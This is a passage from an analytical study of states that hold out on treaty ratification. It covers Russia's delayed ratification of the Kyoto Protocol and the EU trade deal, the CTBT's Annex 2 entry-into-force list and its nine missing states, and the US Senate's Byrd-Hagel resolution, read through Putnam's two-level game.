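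Alexander Golub, an economist at the American campaign group Environmental Defense, gave Henry and Sundstrom the most specific account. He said his organization had acted as a go-between and had suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the Union stopped insisting on world prices for gas. The Union later dropped that demand, and Russia ratified. But Environmental Defense was campaigning for ratification and had an incentive to see its own role as important. Golub's account also leaves open whether anyone in the Kremlin had authorized the suggestion.

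Putin, however, said that Russia "did not package" the two issues, and EU officials told The Economist that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. *Illarionov Makes His Case On Kyoto*, in The Moscow Times, reported that in December 2003 a senior Commission official had noticed that Kasyanov tended to mention Kyoto in one sentence and the WTO in the next, but said that the Commission had received no official proposal to link them.

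These denials do not rule out an informal understanding. Officials could truthfully say that Russia had never raised the idea if a campaign group had carried the suggestion, and each side could understand what the other expected without signing anything. Kotov (2004), in *The EU-Russia Ratification Deal*, treats the summit as an informal agreement that made ratification more likely but brought new risks. The public statements by Yastrzhembsky and Putin are hard to explain if the two issues were unrelated. It is much less certain that Russia had delayed ratification to obtain the trade deal.

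### Delay as a way to raise the price

Henry and Sundstrom argue that Putin kept others unsure of his intentions to obtain inducements from countries that had already ratified. McLean and Stone similarly describe Russia's conduct as brinkmanship. They report that Putin told Valerii Bogomolov, a senior member of his party in parliament, that Russia would probably have to adopt the Protocol at some point, but "neither soon, nor quickly". Their source is a meeting with Bogomolov in June 2004, after the trade deal, and they do not say when Putin made the remark. If he made it before the deal, he expected to ratify while his adviser was publicly ruling it out.

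Delay could win Russia better terms only if the Union feared losing the treaty, and the signals on this also conflicted. After the Moscow conference, a commentary on the environmental news site edie reported that the Union, Canada and most developing countries would keep to the treaty's terms even if Russia backed away. In December, however, an EU official said it would be "suicide" for Europe to follow the Protocol without Russia. If the Russian government believed the official, it had good reason to hold out.

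Russia's threat not to ratify became more credible as its expected income from selling surplus allowances fell. According to Henry and Sundstrom, estimates made in 2001 ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. By 2004, after the United States had withdrawn, a consultancy put the figure at between $150 million and $2 billion. Russia now had much less to lose by staying out. Yuri Safonov, a Moscow economist who favoured ratification, told Henry and Sundstrom that the gains were small compared with Russia's income from oil. The European Union therefore had reason to look for another inducement, and it could offer its consent to Russia's WTO membership.

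Delay also hurt Russia, because companies looking for emission-cutting projects were already going to Central European countries that had ratified, according to the commentary in edie. This loss was probably too small to hurry Putin, since his government seems to have expected little from the Protocol.

### Doubts about growth

The main rival explanation is that Putin did not know whether the Protocol would harm the economy. He wanted to double Russia's output within a decade. Illarionov claimed that in the countries he had studied, each 1 per cent of economic growth came with a 2 per cent rise in carbon dioxide emissions. On that basis, Russia would soon exceed its target and have to buy allowances or stop growing. In an August 2004 paper, his institute calculated that Russia could stay within its limit until 2012 only if its economy grew by no more than 1.25 per cent a year.

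The argument depended on how much carbon each further unit of output would require. Russian emissions were about 30 per cent below their 1990 level, which was the Kyoto limit, so they could rise by about 43 per cent before reaching it. If output doubled, Russia would stay within the limit as long as each 1 per cent of growth added no more than about half a per cent to emissions. At Illarionov's figure of 2 per cent, emissions would have quadrupled.

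Critics replied that growth was making the Russian economy less dependent on carbon, as companies replaced wasteful Soviet equipment. The Commission official called Illarionov's formula "absolutely counterintuitive", since it implied that Russia was becoming less efficient as it modernized. Golub and his colleagues at Environmental Defense estimated that even if output doubled by 2012, emissions would reach only 86 per cent of the permitted level. That implies that emissions would rise by about 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth. They had a stake in the outcome, but World Bank economists also doubted Illarionov's model, and *Problems with Mr Illarionov's Methodology*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, called his method "fundamentally flawed".

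Illarionov was not alone. Ksenia Yudayeva of the Carnegie Moscow Center thought Russia might return to its 1990 emissions by 2008. Yuri Izrael, a prominent climatologist, doubted that human emissions were a significant cause of climate change, and the Academy of Sciences told Putin in a report that the Protocol lacked scientific validity. But more than 250 of the Academy's members signed a petition in favour of ratification.

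Russia ended 2012 with a large unused surplus, so Illarionov's forecast proved wrong. But Putin could not have known that in 2003, and a cautious president might have wanted time to check. Alexei Kokorin, who ran WWF's climate programme in Russia, told Henry and Sundstrom that Putin had moved slowly because he wanted to make sure the critics were wrong.

Russia's public objections to Kyoto were a poor guide to what it would accept. It complained that China and India had no emission limits, which neither country would accept, but it ratified without any change to the text. Some people at the time had taken the objections as a final refusal. *Russia Isn't Bluffing on Kyoto*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank opposed to the treaty, made the sensible argument that a government seeking a better deal would have raised objections that others could meet.

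### Europe, image and presidential control

Several of Henry and Sundstrom's interviewees thought that Putin ratified to show that Russia belonged with Europe. European leaders raised the subject with him repeatedly, partly because WWF's European offices had urged them to. In September 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, told him that ratification would give Russia's partnerships with Europe more legitimacy. Russia's economy minister, German Gref, said shortly before ratification that the Kremlin saw it mainly as a symbolic gesture to improve Russia's image.

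Illarionov eventually said much the same, telling a reporter in autumn 2004 that no Russian official believed in the treaty's merits but that Russia would ratify it as "a gesture toward the European Union", according to The Moscow Times' *Illarionov Says Kyoto Will Be Ratified*. Analysts quoted in the article disagreed about what Russia wanted in return. Many pointed to the WTO. Yudayeva suggested that Putin might hope to soften European criticism of his decision to abolish direct elections for regional governors, or to win support for a Russian resolution on terrorism at the United Nations.

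Concern for Russia's image explains the decision to ratify better than it explains the delay. Henry and Sundstrom observe that if image had been Putin's main motive, he would have ratified much earlier. He may have delayed because he was reluctant to offend the United States. Natalia Olefirenko of Greenpeace noted that he began to retreat from ratification after meeting President George W. Bush in 2003.

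Putin was free to decide on ratification himself. His party controlled the Duma, and a 2003 survey found that four fifths of respondents had never heard of the Protocol. Ministries had disagreed about it, sometimes for reasons unrelated to climate or trade. The economy ministry lost enthusiasm in 2002 when it realized the energy ministry might run the emissions schemes. After Putin announced his decision, nearly every ministry supported it. As McLean and Stone point out, Russia's leverage could not have come from fear that its parliament would reject the treaty, despite Putin's remark that approval was uncertain.

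This concentration of power also limits what outsiders can learn. Korppoo (2016) argues in *Who is driving Russian climate policy?* that scholars can generally observe only the domestic debate over ratification, which was detached from the decision itself. Henry and Sundstrom interviewed fourteen people, and those they quote include campaigners, economists, ministry officials and a member of the Duma, but nobody from Putin's inner circle.

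### Telling a holdout from an undecided state

A government holding out for concessions and an undecided one may both send contradictory signals for years. They should differ in other ways, described below with the evidence on Russia.

| Evidence | Holding out for a price | Undecided | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | Something the others can grant | More information, or changes to the treaty | In public, changes to the treaty; through the go-between, easier terms on gas |
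| Private statements before any concession | The government expects to ratify | The government does not know | Putin reportedly expected to ratify, but the date of his remark is unknown |
| Response to a concession | Ratifies soon afterwards | Waits until it has resolved its doubts | Promised the same day to hurry, and ratified five and a half months later |
| Response to new forecasts | Little change | Changes its position | Ratified three months after Illarionov's institute published its warning |

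The last two rows favour the view that Russia was holding out, though not decisively. By August 2004, Putin may have heard enough to dismiss Illarionov's forecasts. He may also have been undecided in 2002 and holding out by 2004. A government with real doubts loses little by waiting if others may improve their offer, so doubt and holding out can reinforce each other.

Russia's veto also does not explain the timing of the trade deal, because Russia had held the veto since March 2001 and the Union kept up its demand on gas for another three years. By May 2004 the Union had other reasons to settle. Ten countries had joined it three weeks earlier, including former Soviet allies that still had strong economic links to Russia, and the trade talks had lasted six years.

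The Russian case therefore shows that a decisive state can obtain a concession on an unrelated matter at about the time it agrees to ratify, but not how often this happens or whether Russia would have ratified without the concession. It is also unclear whether the European Union would have made the concession anyway. The European Commission's internal records could show whether it had decided to accept staged price increases before anyone mentioned Kyoto. The positions other WTO members took in their own talks with Russia could also help. If countries with no interest in the Protocol also accepted cheap Russian gas, the Union would probably have had to accept it too, and Russia would have gained less from its veto than the deal suggests.

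## The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and its 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, opened for signature in September 1996. By late 2026 it had 179 ratifications but was still not in force, because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it had not done so. No single country can therefore bring it into force by ratifying, as Russia could with the Kyoto Protocol after the American withdrawal.

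### The list in Annex 2

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. Each listed state therefore has a veto, while other countries' ratifications do not count towards the threshold. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, according to an announcement by the treaty's organization in Vienna (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026), but this did not bring entry into force closer because Tonga is not listed in Annex 2.

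A state is on the list if it was taking part in June 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency listed it as having a nuclear power or research reactor. According to Johnson's history *Unfinished Business* (2009), negotiators worded the formula to exclude Iraq because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify. Johnson, a disarmament campaigner, reported on the talks from Geneva.

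The list was mainly aimed at eight states. Five were the nuclear-weapon states recognized by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The others were India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the NPT and were able to build nuclear weapons. In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula that would have covered only these eight. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give India, Israel and Pakistan a recognized nuclear status, and Egypt objected to anything that might legitimize Israel's nuclear status. Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, objected to being in a group of eight but was willing to be included among more than forty states.

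A list based on reactors avoided singling out the eight original targets, but it gave vetoes to 36 more countries. Six of the nine missing states are among those targets: China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The other three, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, can block the treaty only because negotiators chose the longer list. Carlson (2019), in the study *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, points out that 35 of the 44 are non-nuclear members of the NPT, which already forbids them to have nuclear weapons and therefore to test them. North Korea's inclusion turned out to matter because it was in that position in 1996 but later announced its withdrawal from the NPT and tested.

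### Who wanted what in 1996

China, Russia and Britain all insisted that the treaty should not take effect without India, Israel and Pakistan. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Johnson thinks Russia mainly wanted to be sure that China would join, which it may have expected China not to do if India stayed out. Britain saw the treaty chiefly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications "would provide no guarantee of adherence by all—or indeed any" of the countries that mattered.

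The United States was willing to accept entry into force once the five recognized nuclear powers and a number of other states had ratified. It also suggested that, if the five had ratified but others on a list had not, the ratifiers could hold a conference to waive the requirement for the remaining states. Mexico objected that this still let any of the five block the treaty's entry into force. Australia, Japan and many others preferred to require a set number of ratifications without naming particular states.

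Few delegations paid much attention to the entry-into-force clause until the last months of the talks. In May 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, put forward a draft that required ratification by the 37 states due to host certain monitoring stations and laboratories. The clause was intended to tie India, one of the 37, to the treaty. India responded in June by withdrawing its stations from the planned network.

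Ramaker also proposed a way out of deadlock. If the listed states had not all ratified within five years, 75 ratifications would be enough unless a ratifier asked for a conference. The conference could then bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote. A ratifier that disagreed could postpone its own obligations until all the listed states had ratified, so Pakistan could have ratified without being bound before India. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest in the proposal, but Pakistan, China, Russia and Britain rejected it. Johnson considers it ingenious but too complicated and too late.

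The next table applies the main alternatives to the ratifications that existed in late 2026.

| Condition for entry into force | Who suggested it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | Met |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | Met |
| Any 65 states | India, in August 1996 | Met |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden | China, Russia and the United States missing |
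| The five nuclear powers, then a possible waiver for the rest of a list | United States | The same three missing |
| The five, plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain | Six of the eight missing |
| The 44 states in Annex 2 | Ramaker's final text | Nine of the 44 missing |

The table shows that leaving out India, Israel and Pakistan would not have been enough to bring the treaty into force. Even the milder American condition would have depended on the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The table does not show what would have happened under another clause, because countries might have behaved differently.

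### India's objection and China's concession

India had asked for the treaty to include a commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years, arguing that without one, a test ban would preserve the advantage of countries that had already tested. It also objected to Article XIV. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India would accept no language affecting its sovereign right to decide whether to join, and later complained of "implied threats" to make it sign.

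The objection was legally weak, because naming a state in an entry-into-force clause does not oblige it to ratify, and Ramaker put on record that India remained free to decide. Politically, though, the clause made India responsible for the fate of a treaty it had refused. Article XIV also lets ratifying states hold conferences on ways to accelerate ratification, and India worried that this could lead to sanctions, despite Ramaker's assurance that it would not.

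In August India proposed a threshold of any 65 states, apparently without its earlier condition on disarmament. This would have removed India's own veto over entry into force, which suggests that India was not trying to trade its consent for concessions. When the other states refused, India used the Conference's consensus rule to block the text. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, where India had no veto, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the adopted text still allowed India to prevent the treaty from entering into force. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign and that, as long as Article XIV remained, "this Treaty will never enter into force".

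India might not have joined even under an easier entry-into-force clause. According to later reports cited by Johnson, a short-lived Indian government had authorized nuclear tests in May 1996, and India carried out tests two years later. But doubt about whether India would join was a reason not to make the treaty's entry into force depend on it. In June 1996 the American analyst George Perkovich warned in a memo that requiring India to join would be "self defeating" if it was unlikely to do so.

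China, by contrast, won a late change. The United States had said Ramaker's text of 28 June should not be reopened, but then agreed to reopen it because China wanted on-site inspections to be harder to approve. Under the final text, an inspection needs at least 30 votes in the treaty's 51-member executive council. Negotiators believed this change could secure China's signature, and China did sign. They did not expect a concession to secure India's. The concession therefore went to a state that seemed ready to join on slightly better terms, well before ratification became an issue.

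### Russia's revocation and the threats to test

Nine of the 44 states had also not ratified the treaty when Johnson wrote in 2009. Indonesia ratified in 2012, leaving eight, but Russia revoked its 2000 ratification in November 2023, which brought the number back to nine.

President Putin presented the revocation as putting Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia said that it would remain a signatory, keep its monitoring stations running and not test unless the United States did. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Because it was not, Russia needed only a domestic law and a notice to the depositary. A named-state requirement is met only when all the ratifications exist at the same time, so a long wait gives governments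 more opportunities to revoke ratifications as well as to add them.

In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time*, that President Trump had accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both countries deny. In a September 2026 speech, *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads an American group that supports the treaty, said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year but was probably still exploring its options. He also said that progress on the nine missing ratifications had stopped.

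### Why nobody has reason to pay for one ratification

Suppose that entry into force is worth 100 to the states that want it, and that each of the nine missing states has an even chance of ratifying, regardless of what the others do. If supporters secure one ratification, the chance that the other eight will all follow is 1 in 256, so that ratification is worth about 0.4 to them as a step towards entry into force. If the other eight had already ratified, the last ratification could be worth up to 100.

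Supporters could promise to pay a holdout only once the treaty entered into force. They would then risk nothing, but the holdout would have only a 1 in 256 chance of being paid. Russia could expect a reward for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol because its ratification was enough to bring that treaty into force. None of the nine test-ban holdouts can yet do this alone, although each can block the treaty.

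The calculation changes if some states would follow others. Suppose China and Russia would certainly follow the United States, India and Pakistan would act together, as would Egypt, Iran and Israel, and North Korea would decide alone. If each of the other three groups has an even chance of ratifying, American ratification raises the chance of entry into force by 12.5 percentage points, more than thirty times as much as before. This is one reason supporters concentrate on the United States, but they have little to offer it because the obstacle has been a lack of votes in the Senate.

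A ratification can also be valuable before the treaty enters into force, because it strengthens the expectation that nobody will test. Some governments wanted India to ratify in 2008, when nuclear exporters agreed to open civilian trade with it. According to Johnson, they could not make ratification a condition without American support, and the Bush administration, which opposed the test ban, did not ask for it. India thus received a large benefit that other states might have offered in exchange for ratification.

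### States waiting for one another

Many of the holdouts appear to be waiting for other states to join first. Pakistan voted for the treaty in 1996 but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed. China has supported the treaty in public but has not ratified it ahead of the United States. Johnson thought ratification by China would set an example for North Korea, Egypt and Iran, and help others put pressure on India and the United States.

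In the Middle East, Egypt seems to be waiting for Israel and perhaps Iran to ratify, and Johnson thought neither Egypt nor Iran would do so unless sure that Israel would too. She also reports suggestions that Israel would have ratified years earlier if the Bush administration had not discouraged it. If so, Egypt's and Iran's decisions depend on Israel's, which has in turn depended on Washington's position.

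Fear of being bound alone does not fully explain this waiting. Under Article XIV, Pakistan could ratify and still have no obligations under the treaty until India ratified too. British officials expected this protection to persuade Pakistan to sign, after which India would feel isolated and follow, but Pakistan did not sign.

A state may decline to sign partly because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force. If Pakistan had signed in 1996, critics could have accused it of breaching that duty when it tested in 1998, shortly after India. Until the threshold is met, the treaty's own obligations do not bind a state, but this duty applies once it signs, and going back on a signature can still do political damage. A government may also want to keep its consent for later bargaining, or may simply use its rival's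 absence as an excuse.

If states are waiting for each other, they could agree to ratify on the same day, as Britain and France did in 1998. Johnson suggested this for India and Pakistan, but doubted that Pakistan would still follow India automatically. The 2008 trade deal had angered Pakistan's leaders, and she thought they might now ask for a lot in return. She thought joint ratification by Egypt, Iran and Israel was politically unlikely because it would mean admitting that their decisions were linked.

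### The last holdout's price

If eight of the nine ratified, the last would be pivotal and could seek concessions in return for ratifying. How much it could get would depend on whether the others believed they could go ahead without it. Carlson reports broad agreement that something should be done if only one state, such as North Korea, were missing, but no agreement on what. But he thinks it highly unlikely that the ratifying states would go ahead without the United States, because it is important to the treaty's aims and funding.

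All nine holdouts have the same legal veto, but other states could more credibly threaten to go ahead without some of them than without others. As the last holdout, Egypt could probably win fewer concessions than China could, because Egypt already cannot lawfully test, while a ban without China would leave out a country whose testing worries other states.

### What works without entry into force

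Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty. Since it opened for signature, only three have openly tested: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017. Hall (2026) notes in *30 years later* that North Korea has not tested since.

The treaty is not the only reason states stopped testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before formal negotiations began. The American government also funded ways to maintain its weapons without explosions. The treaty's influence is easier to see in China and France, which stopped in 1996, the year it was completed. Carlson concludes that states generally refrain from testing but probably do not yet have a firmly established duty to do so under customary law, which arises from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

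The signatories also built much of the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, 297 had been certified by 2019. More than twenty stations recorded the tremor from North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was equivalent to less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Two weeks later, a station about 7,000 kilometres away in Canada detected radioactive gas from the test.

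Signatories, including some that have not ratified, pay for this work. The budget was $132 million in 2018. Contributions follow the UN scale, under which the United States pays the largest share. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring.

The main thing missing is the right to inspect a suspected test site at short notice. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's director said in October that data from the treaty's monitoring system and other seismic networks were inconclusive. An inspection might have helped settle the matter, but the executive council that would order one does not exist until the treaty is in force. In 2023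 Jill Hruby, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed a partial substitute in which the United States, Russia and China could let each other's observers bring radiation detectors to experiments that are not supposed to produce a nuclear chain reaction. Only those three countries would need to agree.

Provisional operation also weakens the incentives to bargain, because states already receive monitoring data and benefit from the near-halt in testing. Entry into force would add less than it would have in 1996, so states have less reason to offer a holdout concessions, and the holdout has less to gain by joining. A return to testing would partly restore these incentives by reminding governments of the value of a binding ban, but it could also make the nuclear powers less willing to accept one.

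### Ways round the list

Lawyers have suggested several ways to give the treaty legal force without all 44 ratifications. One is a new treaty with the same content and an easier threshold. The legal scholar David Koplow has proposed a shorter version, in which states would agree that the existing treaty is in force among themselves. Either might require parliaments to ratify again. If some current ratifiers stayed out, they and the states that joined would also have different obligations under what was meant to be a single ban.

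The treaty's amendment procedure applies only after entry into force, so it cannot be used to remove states from the Annex 2 list while their ratifications are still needed for entry into force. Changing the list through a separate agreement has a partial precedent in the 1982 convention on the law of the sea. Rich countries disliked that convention's rules on seabed mining, and governments changed the rules' effect through another agreement before the convention entered into force. However, that agreement brought in states that had objected, whereas removing names from Annex 2 would mean going ahead without the states removed.

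A waiver would leave the list in place, but the states that have ratified would declare that they no longer insist on ratification by every state on it. They would then set up the treaty's institutions and behave as if it were in force. Carlson thinks this could work if all of them agreed, because "the law will follow the facts". But a state that ratified on the understanding that China and the United States would also be bound has not consented to a treaty without them, and the others cannot force it to accept one. Negotiators also rejected a waiver in 1996, and India and others received assurances that the conferences under Article XIV would not have the power to grant one. Carlson replies that the ratifying states are free to read the article differently today. But those conferences decide by consensus, so a single ratifier could block a waiver.

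Provisional application has the clearest basis in general treaty law. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally for 47 years. The test-ban treaty has no such provision, so the negotiating states would have to agree. Carlson interprets this group as the states that took part in adopting the treaty at the United Nations, which would include several holdouts. He thinks a General Assembly resolution could express their agreement. If agreement instead required each state's consent, India could object to this route too.

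Austria had proposed provisional application during the talks. The United States opposed it, arguing that it would lack the legal force needed to investigate a suspected violation without the suspect's cooperation. Johnson later recommended it only as a last resort, once all but one or two holdouts had joined. Her draft would have applied nearly all of the treaty to states that had ratified, unless they opted out.

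None of these four options would bind a state that refused to take part. If China stayed out, inspectors would still have no right to visit Lop Nur. Supporters would risk a split among themselves, and perhaps the loss of American funding, for rules that would apply mainly to countries already following them. They also disagree about whether going ahead would increase or reduce pressure on the holdouts. Carlson therefore judged all four options unrealistic in 2019, and ratifying states have adopted none of them since.

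He saw more promise in smaller steps, such as having willing states provisionally apply only the ban on testing. This would avoid disputes over institutions and money, but would not create inspections. The UN Security Council could impose a ban on every country, including those that have not signed, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its decisions. In 2016 the Council only called on states not to test.

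### The case for the clause

Defenders of Article XIV had a serious argument that the treaty could not achieve its purpose without the named states. Most countries cannot carry out a nuclear test, so a treaty that entered into force with 65 of them might have changed very little. The nuclear powers would also have been reluctant to give up testing permanently while a rival remained free to continue.

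Supporters of the clause could add that there might have been no treaty without it. China and Russia told Ramaker they would not negotiate on a text that left out India, Israel and Pakistan, and he feared the talks would have to start again.

Some evidence suggests that this threat was partly a bluff. A former American official recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if the Geneva talks failed, the five nuclear powers should conclude the treaty among themselves and open it to others later. If the recollection is correct, Russia could have accepted a treaty that did not depend on India. Britain's government told Weston at the end of June 1996 to be more flexible, after President Clinton raised the matter with the prime minister, but the instruction came too late to affect the text. China's position is less clear. Its ambassador called the inclusion of India, Israel and Pakistan very important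 but, unlike some other issues, he did not describe it as a condition for signing. Johnson, who favoured a looser clause, bases her account of what these governments would have accepted partly on later recollections, which Ramaker did not have when he judged their threats.

The clause has been much less successful at bringing in the states it was meant to include. India and Pakistan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Johnson argues that a looser threshold can put more pressure on a holdout, because the other states can start without it. She cites the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Clinton administration warned that the United States would be excluded from important posts and decisions if it stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention in April 1997, days before it entered into force.

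A looser threshold would probably not have settled the dispute over Lop Nur, since China might still have stayed out. Its clearest benefit would have been to bind the nuclear powers that did ratify. Britain and France had ratified by 1998, and Russia by 2000. If Russia had ratified under a looser threshold, it could not have left in 2023 just by revoking its ratification.

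## The Byrd–Hagel resolution and legislatures as holdouts

The United States signed both the Kyoto Protocol and the nuclear test ban but ratified neither. President Bill Clinton wanted both treaties but could not get the required two-thirds majority in the Senate. A state may therefore withhold ratification because its legislature will not approve a treaty that its government wants.

### Bargaining at two tables

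Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with one another, and each must then win approval at home from a legislature or others whose cooperation it needs. A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that its domestic ratifiers would approve. Ratifiers can only accept or reject an agreement, because any amendment reopens the talks. Governments can conclude a treaty only if their win-sets overlap.

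A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also lets the other side push for more, because it knows the negotiator can give way. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". According to Schelling's conjecture, a government constrained at home can bargain harder, because the other parties must satisfy its legislature or lose the deal.

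Suppose countries X and Y are negotiating how far Y will cut its emissions. X's ratifiers will approve any treaty that makes Y cut by at least 4 per cent. Y's legislature has nine members, who would accept cuts of up to 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 6, 5, 4 and 3 per cent respectively. The negotiators settle halfway between the lowest and highest cuts that both countries would ratify.

| Votes needed in Y | Largest cut Y can ratify (%) | Cuts both can ratify (%) | Agreed cut (%) |
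|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 10 | 4 to 10 | 7 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 9 of 9 | 3 | None | No treaty |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to two thirds lowers Y's cut from 7 to 5 per cent, although no legislator has changed their mind. A unanimity rule prevents a treaty, because one member will accept no more than 3 per cent and X insists on 4.

Legislators can also hold out deliberately. Under the two-thirds rule, the member whose limit is 6 would accept a cut of 5, but may vote against it if X seems willing to come down to 4. Putnam suggests this might explain the conduct of Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition to the Treaty of Versailles in 1919.

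A government that signs a treaty and fails to ratify it may have changed its mind, or it may have been unable to get the votes in its legislature. Putnam calls the second case involuntary defection. Other governments often cannot tell which happened, and a negotiator who no longer wants the treaty has an incentive to blame the legislature.

### The sixty-seventh senator

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 are present, 67 must vote in favour, so 34 can block it. The 17 least populous states, with about 7 per cent of the population, elect 34 senators. If senators are ranked from most to least willing to approve the treaty, the sixty-seventh senator's vote decides whether it passes.

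That senator can demand concessions in return for a vote. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two Panama Canal treaties by 68 votes to 32, with one vote to spare. Putnam reports that President Jimmy Carter had offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements. Senator Dennis DeConcini of Arizona made his vote conditional on wording that allowed the United States to use military force in Panama to keep the canal open. Carter accepted this wording, and so did Panama, after coming close to rejecting the treaties.

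Some senators can stop a treaty before any vote. In *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements*, a participant recalls that the chairman of the foreign relations committee and its senior member from the other party both had to agree to give treaties priority. Staff tried to keep outside groups from noticing even uncontroversial treaties, which they feared would become partisan issues.

### What the Senate asked for in 1997

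In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, brought a resolution on the climate talks to a vote. It passed 95 to 0, with five senators absent. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) lists 65 sponsors, nearly twice the number needed to block a treaty.

The resolution advised against signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new emission limits for industrialized countries without also including "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It expressed only the "sense of the Senate", so it bound neither the president nor any senator in a later vote. Other governments could still see from it how a ratification vote might go.

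The first condition contradicted the Berlin Mandate of 1995, in which the parties to the UN climate convention, including the United States, had exempted developing countries from new commitments in the Kyoto round. Byrd called the exemption a "fundamental blunder".

At Kyoto the other governments kept to the mandate and dropped a draft article that would have let developing countries accept limits voluntarily. The Clinton administration agreed to a treaty that bound only industrialized countries. It signed the Protocol in November 1998, but Clinton said he would not submit it to the Senate until major developing countries participated meaningfully, and he never submitted it.

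The resolution thus failed to change the treaty in the way the Senate had asked. The entry-into-force threshold helps explain why other governments could disregard the resolution. No single country could block the Protocol, so the Senate could only deprive it of the largest emitter in the group.

The resolution had more effect afterwards. When President George W. Bush rejected the Protocol in March 2001, he cited the 95–0 vote and closely followed the resolution's two conditions, objecting that the Protocol exempted countries such as China and India and would seriously harm the economy. That withdrawal made Russia pivotal. Biniaz finds in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution influenced the climate diplomacy of the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations. In a later piece for Columbia Law School, she writes that the Bush administration sought a flexible agreement with commitments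 from China, but ran out of time and probably lacked the credibility to draw others away from the Kyoto model.

### Bargaining position, refusal or free vote

The debate supports three readings of the vote. *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), the transcript in the Congressional Record, shows that Byrd treated the resolution as a bargaining position. He thought human activity was probably warming the climate and wanted action to begin at once. He said developing countries' first commitments "could be relatively modest" and need not match American ones. He expected the resolution to strengthen the American negotiators. John Kerry, a Democrat who favoured a treaty, likewise called it a question of "negotiating tactics".

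Hagel spoke more like someone who wanted no treaty. He called the need for a treaty "questionable" and the harm it would do certain, and said the scientific evidence did not show there was a problem. He also opposed any form of emissions trading, even though trading would have reduced the cost to American companies and so made the second condition easier to meet. The resolution did not define "serious harm", so a senator could find that almost any treaty caused it. Kerry told the Senate that some of the sponsors "do not want any treaty".

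Many other senators risked little by voting for the resolution. No treaty text existed yet, and senators who disagreed about nearly everything else could all ask for more from China. Kerry voted in favour after saying that he saw nothing in the resolution inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied within minutes that the resolution plainly was inconsistent with it, and Kerry corrected himself. They also differed in emphasis over the phrase "within the same compliance period". Kerry thought it allowed a poor country several more years to reach its goal, while Byrd stressed that a promise to negotiate later was unacceptable.

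All three readings probably fit some of the 95 senators, and we cannot tell from a unanimous vote how many held each view. Other governments needed to know whether at least 34 senators agreed with Hagel. If so, the Senate was refusing, and even binding limits on China would not have secured ratification. If fewer did, a treaty with some commitments from developing countries might have passed. Clinton decided not to submit the Protocol, so this was never tested, though he presumably expected to lose.

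### The test-ban vote of October 1999

The Senate did vote on the nuclear test ban. Clinton submitted the treaty in September 1997, and Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the foreign relations committee, kept it in committee for almost two years. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings, and in September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up other Senate business. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, was by then confident of defeating the treaty and offered a quick vote, according to the Arms Control Association.

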